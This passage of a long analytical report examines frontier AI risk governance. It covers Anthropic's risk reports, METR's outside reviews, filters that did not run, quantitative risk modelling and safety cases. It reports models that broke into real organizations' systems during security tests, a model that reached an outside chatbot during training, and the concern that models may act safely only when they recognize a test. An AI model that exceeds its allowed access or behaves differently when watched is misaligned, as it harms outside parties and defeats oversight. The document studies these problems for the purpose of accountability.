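| 4 | 1.15% |
| 5 | 1.20% |

With five developers, each can correctly say that withdrawing its model would cut the chance by only 0.05 percentage points. These marginal risks add up to 0.25 points, but the five models together cause the full 1.2 points. The other 0.95 points don't appear in any developer's figure. Every developer could therefore meet a strict limit on marginal risk while the public faced a total risk that no developer would have accepted if its model alone had caused it.

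Anthropic's rules partly address this. They require Anthropic to acknowledge in its report when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic relies partly on the marginal argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the example, readers would at least learn about the 1.20%.

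OpenAI sets different limits. It may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer blocks 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 60%. Preventing a drop that large therefore depends mainly on the condition about overall risk, which is itself a marginal risk judgment.

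The argument is also much weaker for harm that a model causes by itself. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use another company's model, but there is no reason to think another developer's model would have broken into Hugging Face if OpenAI had not run its July test.

Events in late 2026 offer some support for Anthropic's claim that it is still willing to stop. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (PBS News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic did this without the old promise in place. But a short delay is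 a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite one, and the decision to end it rests with the same executives who began it.

The pressure to end it will probably grow, since ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that selling shares to the public will bring new demands for profit. The Trust is the obvious check on that pressure, because its members hold no equity and, according to Anthropic (2026), are independent of management and investors. But the policy gives the Trust a vote on a risk report only when the marginal risk argument plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who normally sign, makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and so may also decide whether anyone else has to sign.

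## Who checks the AI developers' sign-offs, and what have the checks found?

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second periodic risk report, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer sign off. Several reviewers have since examined parts of the report, most importantly METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks it reviewed in November were low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed a threshold that the report treated as not yet crossed.

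### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on July 15. These include Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally but doesn't plan to release it. The report deals with three dangers. A model might act against its developer's wishes in a high-stakes setting, which Anthropic calls misalignment. AI might automate so much research, including AI research, that progress becomes dangerously fast. A model might also help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

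Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models attacked real organizations during security tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain. It also rated the risk from automated research low, with less confidence than before. No rating rose above "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

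In the long critique *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with disclosing problems it could have kept to itself, but is inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. A premise of Anthropic's report is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, in which case the total can't be very low. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the report doesn't treat cyberattacks as one of the main dangers, since cyber incidents are what changed the rating.

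Anthropic had also rewritten two of its thresholds. The new one for automated AI research is more detailed, and Mowshowitz finds it harder to follow but acceptable. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that its models did not meet the new threshold. It acknowledged in the report that the models may give relevant attackers significant help, so they may well have met the old one.

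### The filters that did not run

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, which are filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms without the filters, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

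The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so nobody received a warning about suspicious conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted such a weapon. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer, a person who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

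After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | Number that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not given |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. The evidence is weakest for the red-teamers, the group an attacker would probably have joined. Even if 35 of their 378 conversations had been real attempts to build a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. The check also relied on Sonnet 5 to flag the right conversations.

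Anthropic's February report rated this risk "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. The company has now retroactively raised that rating to "low". The residual risk that the February signers accepted therefore assumed a control that was missing from a large body of traffic. Federal assessors test whether controls work because a security plan can describe a filter accurately and still be wrong about where it runs. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems had become more likely.

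In April 2026, an outside tip exposed a second failure that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### A review by Claude

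Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 whether a draft of the misalignment section misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticized one part as more reassuring than the full record justified. It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment.

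Anthropic called these criticisms fair and published them, but it did not fully address the first two before releasing the report. The reviewer, a Claude model, began by noting its conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. If such models were misaligned, their reviews would be least reliable when they were most needed. Still, readers learned about the redacted incident because Anthropic ran the review and published it.

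### METR's reviews of October and November

On October 20, METR published the first outside review of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept its conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the stated facts, but they have little chance of discovering that a filter was off.

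METR had far more information for its second review, which covered automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report, data on how it trains its models, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

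A model crosses this threshold if AI progress at Anthropic is twice as fast as it was before AI began contributing much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's companion study estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 18 months before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, so METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

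METR could agree about the risk and still doubt the threshold judgment because the threshold is only an early warning. Anthropic most fears that AI research will speed itself up until effective computing power grows at least a thousandfold in a single year. Doubling the pace falls far short of that, but a developer that misses the warning has less time to prepare.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster competitors are part of the danger. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could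 not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

The review also came almost four months after the report's cutoff date. By then METR had published evaluations of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The review's findings could influence the next sign-off, but they came too late to affect the one under review.

### What preparing for a reviewer turned up

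Outside review can help even before the reviewer reads anything. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) criticized the company for not fully answering several questions, including whether it could affirm that these were the only incidents.

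Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The first search had relied on an AI agent because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic might not have found its mistake so soon if it hadn't needed to give METR a complete set.

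### How METR's access changed

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments with a pilot in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR disagreed on some details but accepted the conclusion. It saw the text Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic asked it whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said METR had no financial relationship with the company.

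In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The material METR saw for that review included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

METR's harshest published criticism came in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the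 model. Someone who relied on the report to sign off in February would therefore have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence.

Anthropic planned to correct the public report, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision. Readers could see both the mistake and the correction, much as NIST wants an assessor's original finding to be kept on file.

METR had also been testing a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read those models' reasoning. They could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

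But access didn't improve steadily. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to be confident.

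For its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR worked without pay. It wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced a much closer arrangement in which a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and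 Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Access to training matters because an unreleased model can do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. On-site evaluators can also ask about problems that the company hasn't thought to report.

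OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

Some outsiders have tested safeguards directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. In October, METR published the results of a similar test at OpenAI, which it ran with an employee of the research group Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Such tests are the closest equivalent to a federal control assessor's work, and the kind of check most likely to find a filter that isn't running.

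Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own account on August 4, and a further independent report appeared in October alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A state evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for its budget, but the institute's tests exposed outsiders to a risk they had not agreed to. It no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

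### Who can silence a reviewer

The table compares METR's two recent arrangements at Anthropic with the federal reviewers.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What can keep findings from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 20 review | Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic can require some redactions |
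| Inspector general | The law assigns the role | Congress | The agency can black out sensitive details |
| Third-party assessor of a cloud service | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The assessor may avoid criticizing a client in writing |

METR can criticize the company it reviews more freely than a paid assessor can. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But unlike an inspector general, it has no legal right of access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little except complain publicly.

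Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, because a government backs those supervisors.

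The criticism of METR's authority is hard to dispute. The criticism of its independence is weaker, since METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned the company's threshold judgment in November. But in its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating. Anthropic may have been right each time, but these reviews can't show how METR would behave, or how Anthropic would respond, if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

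None of these reviewers can stop a release. Inspectors general can't shut down a federal system either, as OPM's inspector general found with the 11 unauthorized systems, but an authorizing official can. At an AI developer, even a damning review goes to the company's own executives.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic has mostly invited outside reviewers voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's February 2026 policy promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking thorough public reviews of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review but had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least do so next time.

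In early November, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR published its findings on November 5. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could say this without conceding that its August judgment was wrong.

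It is less clear that the statement obliges Anthropic to commission an outside review. In the August report, the company listed four safeguards that it planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security
- complete logs of critical AI development work, with AI searching them for problems
- systematic assessments of its models' alignment
- an internal red team that finds more ways around the safeguards than participants in its public bounty programs do

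None of these requires an outside reviewer. Unless another part of the policy requires one, the next risk report would get an outside review only if the Trust asked for it or Anthropic chose to invite a reviewer.

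## Can the risk of a frontier AI model be estimated well enough to accept it?

The threshold that METR and Anthropic disagreed about measures how fast AI research is moving, not how likely a catastrophe is. Most limits in AI developers' policies have the same gap, because they describe what a model can do but not how much harm would follow.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, while a *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. Ziosi and colleagues give examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable,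 and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, probably because they can test a capability themselves before release. To estimate a risk, they would also need information that mostly lies outside the company: how many people want to misuse the model, how well the targets defend themselves, and how much damage a successful attack does.

A drawback of capability thresholds is that equally capable models can carry very different risks. Suppose two developers have equally good hacking models. One offers its model to 200 vetted security teams, and the other lets anyone download it. Both models have crossed the same threshold, but criminals can freely use only the downloadable one.

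California's SB 53 sets only part of a risk threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This specifies the size of the harm but sets no limit on its probability.

### A dollar estimate for AI-assisted ransomware

The most detailed attempt to estimate such a risk covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the nonprofit SaferAI, models the risk from nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by state hackers. Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds because a developer that never measures the risk can't say how much its safeguards reduce it.

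The first step was to estimate the yearly harm each kind of attack would cause without AI. In one scenario, skilled criminal groups break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their computers and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Best estimate without AI | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | Reports on ransomware gangs |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | The groups' likely working capacity and past successes |
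| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Nine steps, each with its own estimate |
| Cost of each success | $0.8 million | Industry surveys of ransoms and recovery costs |

Multiplying the four factors gives about $102 million a year. Some of the factors rest on many successive guesses. To get 10 groups, the researchers started with about 700 criminal affiliates and assumed that about 200 were ten-person groups. They kept the 40% they thought would target companies of this size, then the 40% that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29% that get in through software flaws. Their estimate ranges from 1 to 40 groups.

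The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step that must work for the attack to succeed. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics. An attacker has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running malicious code, a 65% chance of spreading to other machines, and so on.

They then connected these factors to what an AI model can do, using two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. Nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

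This took so much work that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For all nine, the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five invented security experts. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. These are the results for ransomware, using the simulated experts:

| AI available to criminals | Most likely harm per year | 5th to 95th percentile |
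|---|---|---|
| The best models of October 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest test tasks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $102 million baseline and the $103 million estimate for the 2025 models are not directly comparable, so the $1 million difference does not measure how much the models added. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The human experts also expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

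The top of the range in the first row is about 200 times the bottom, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The row is also out of date. AI models have improved so much since October 2025 that the second row is probably the better guide. Jackson and colleagues list saturated tests, on which the best models already score near the maximum, among the field's growing problems.

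### How close is this to FAIR?

SaferAI's method has nearly the same structure as FAIR. The number of groups times the attempts each makes corresponds to FAIR's threat event frequency, the nine steps to its vulnerability, and the cost of each success to its loss magnitude. Both methods use experts' ranges and a simulation. But a FAIR analysis counts only the losses of the organization that commissions it, while SaferAI's method counts those of every victim, so it is better suited to a decision that mostly affects outsiders.

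Its output is also less useful to a signer because the range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion describes uncertainty about the average year. An executive can't use it to read off the chance that next year's harm will pass $1 billion, as they could with a loss exceedance curve. The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers might prefer that figure, and that experts find rare, extreme losses hard to estimate.

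Murray and colleagues also assume that no safeguards limit criminals' use of the AI and that defenders don't improve their security in response. This makes the figures closer to inherent risk than to residual risk, in the terms of the hospital example. They suggest multiplying the figures by the chance that criminals get past the safeguards, but left this step out because reports suggested that determined attackers usually could. An executive deciding whether to release a model would need this step, since the decision depends largely on how strong the safeguards are.

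### Bands instead of dollars

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method from nuclear engineering. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a disaster into smaller failures, estimates the chance of each and combines the estimates. Its first large-scale use was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The method works well when engineers can list most of the ways a plant can fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model.

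Assessors work through four aspects of the AI system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its *affordances* (what it can reach and act on, such as the internet), and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from each aspect to possible harms, and backward from a harm to what the system would need to cause it. They then assign each risk to a band, record their assumptions and doubts in a workbook, and collect the results on a report card.

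The inputs are mostly the assessors' own judgments, guided by written scales, and the output has no single probability or dollar figure. Like FAIR, the method requires a path from cause to harm and a record of each assumption. But as with the colored matrix, two risks in the same band can differ greatly in size. A signer could use the report card to find dangers that a narrower analysis missed, but would have trouble using it to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

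### Three harms with very different records

Cyberattacks are the easiest of the main dangers to estimate, because criminals attack companies every day. Murray and colleagues could compare their ransomware figures with actual payments. They estimated that their ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, or about $600 million when scaled up to all affiliates. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. The check is rough, and the scaling reuses some of the estimate's assumptions, but it would probably have exposed an estimate that was 50 times too high.

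The check covers only the baseline. Incident records seldom show whether the attackers used AI or how much it helped. Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI becomes a routine part of attacks, because there will be no recent attacks without AI for comparison.

Biological attacks have a much shorter record. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without killing anyone, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. A handful of cases can't establish how often people try or how often they succeed. *Uplift studies* compare people who do a task with AI to people who do it without, but they measure only relative improvement at a few steps of an attack.

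Suppose someone makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every five years, and that without AI each attempt has between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of causing mass deaths. If AI doubles that chance, it adds between 0.02 and 1 percentage point to the annual risk. Even if we measured the doubling perfectly, the added risk would be uncertain by a factor of 50, because the chance without AI is uncertain by that much. These figures are invented, but real estimates face the same difficulty.

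There is no record of a catastrophe from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, show that a model can get out of a test and into a real company's systems, but they are little help in estimating the chance that such an escape leads to a disaster.

Estimates of this risk are therefore mostly judgment. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, for example, turns an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into an interactive calculation in which readers enter their own assumptions. Two people who reach 1% and 40% can see which step they disagree about, but they have no reference data to check who is right.

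*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's successful use of expert judgment. Using AI models as the experts is more questionable. Jackson and colleagues point out that relying on models to estimate the danger from systems like themselves is circular. This problem is most serious for loss of control, where the models' reliability is in doubt.

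### How much can clean tests prove?

A developer might try to avoid this guesswork by testing the model many times. If the model never does anything dangerous in those tests, a simple statistical formula called the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the risk.

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* that gives no failures at least 5% of the time. It is about 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. After 3,000, it is 0.1%. To lower it to one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails.

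A failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough either. A model that receives 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day. That is tolerable if each failure is a rude reply, but far too often if a single failure could help someone start an epidemic.

Aviation has the same problem. Showing by flight tests alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion flight-hours without that failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead combine tests of the parts with an understanding of how those parts fail together.

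The rule also assumes that the trials are representative of real use, which they aren't when attackers search for requests that work and reuse them. Suppose a filter blocks requests for attack code, but 1 in 100,000 random phrasings gets through. Testers who try 10,000 random phrasings have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A criminal whose software tries 500,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The criminal then uses that phrasing every time and perhaps posts it online. The testers' bound was correct for random requests, but nearly all of this criminal's requests now succeed.

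A model that recognizes tests also breaks the assumption. Suppose it acts safely whenever a task looks like a test but does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks. Three million clean tests would provide no evidence about those real tasks, and running more would not help. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop listed this among their concerns about test results. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than customers will have later.

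Testers can attack the safeguards directly, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI. This finds more weaknesses than random requests do, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. If a skilled team fails to get through in three weeks, the developer learns only that this team needs more than three weeks. Each new version of the model also needs new tests.

### From separate estimates to one decision

Even if the signer had a good estimate for each danger, they would have to combine the estimates. Suppose a developer accepts any catastrophic risk below 1% a year, and its model poses five independent risks of 0.9% each. Each risk is below the limit, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 4.4% a year. If the risks instead all depended on the same filter, they would not be independent, and the chance of at least one might be lower, but several could happen together.

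Ziosi and colleagues find that, under their policies, developers mostly decide on one risk at a time, and that the total risk is either left out or not stated. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to judge the overall risk, but there is no agreed way to add together stolen money, deaths, manipulation and rights violations. There is also no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model.

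Some older industries allow one risk to increase if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. A developer might argue that its model offsets a small increase in biological risk by helping hospitals fix security flaws. To check this, someone would need to decide how many prevented hospital outages make up for one death in an epidemic. The people who benefit may also differ from those put at greater risk.

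Whether a model passes can depend on the safety margin its developer chooses. Suppose a developer will accept up to $500 million a year in average harm from the ransomware scenario. The most likely figure for the 2025 models, $103 million, is within that limit, but the range extends to $1.75 billion. The EU code requires a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave one out when they apply their thresholds.

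The margin may also need to be larger than the range suggests, because a risk model covers only the scenarios its makers chose. Many of the coverage problems that concerned the workshop's experts would therefore probably make the total too low. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates more suitable for comparing safeguards than for proving safety.

The EU code lets a developer express its risk estimate as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate". A signer who sees only the label can't tell whether the worst plausible case is twice the best guess or 17 times as large, as it is for ransomware.

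### Are rough numbers better than none?

Supporters of quantification argue that numbers help experts find out why they disagree. Two experts may argue over whether a risk is low or moderate without learning why they differ, but if one expects 12 criminal groups and the other expects 60, they can look for evidence of the number. Murray and colleagues published their detailed estimates partly so that other experts could challenge them.

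Numbers can also show when a risk is getting close to a limit, which is why *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends quantitative thresholds. It proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as new evidence comes in. If a new test suggests that criminals can now break into a computer system more easily, the estimate for the whole attack changes too.

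Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Adding detail to a risk model can make this worse. A risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and most current risk models assume that they aren't. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it.

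The critics are right that a best guess can't show that a catastrophic risk is small enough. But estimates can still support some decisions. If even the low end of an honestly estimated range is above the limit, the developer should refuse to accept the risk. If the high end is below the limit and the range covers the important scenarios, the developer has a reasonable basis for accepting it. If the limit falls within the range, as in the $500 million example, the estimate can't settle the decision, and an executive who signs off is relying on something other than it.

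Several rough models may also support the same decision even if their estimates of the total harm differ. Suppose one model's estimate is $50 million a year and another's is $900 million, but in both, checking customers' identities would prevent more harm than a better filter. The developer then knows which to build first, but still doesn't know whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Safety cases as an alternative

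Because a safety case is an argument, it doesn't have to reduce a model's risks to one number. It might claim that a model won't significantly help ransomware gangs, and support this with narrower claims, such as that filters check all customer traffic and that staff close suspicious accounts within an hour. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer who asked for proof that the filters ran on *all* traffic might have discovered Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms much sooner.

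Jackson and colleagues treat the output of a risk model as one kind of evidence for a safety case. But a safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly and has so many poorly understood risks. A well-organized safety case could make the person signing off more confident than the evidence warrants.

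Britain introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, and assurance specialists think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) mainly criticize the research that developers draw on. Much of that research makes the case for safety at release, when tests have failed to find dangerous behavior. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

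They also found an example that went straight from test evidence to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A signer needs that argument. If a model failed 40 hacking tasks, for example, someone would still have to explain why those tasks cover what a criminal would try. Without that explanation, a safety case can become what specialists call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the organization has already made.

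Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. For an AI model, it could record whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, why it chose its training method and what it did when a safeguard failed. This record would give the signer evidence that tests at release can't provide. The safety case would probably still be weaker than an aircraft's, because engineers understand how a wing fails much better than AI developers understand how a training decision affects a model's behavior.

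For the worst outcomes, a developer can sometimes remove a path to harm instead of estimating its probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favors firm guarantees against events that nobody should accept, and probabilities for the rest. A model trained on a system with no internet connection can't attack an outside company over the internet, however capable it is. But the developer has to prove that there is no connection, which OpenAI couldn't have done in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot.

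## Would an authorization regime work for frontier AI?

An authorization regime for frontier AI would bar a developer from releasing a model until a named official had accepted its residual risk in writing. The same rule would apply to the developer's internal use of any model above a set level of capability. The official would base the decision on evidence from independent testers, and the authorization would have conditions and an end date.

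An authorization rule has to cover internal use because a model can do harm before any customer has it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports.

A letter for an invented model might read:

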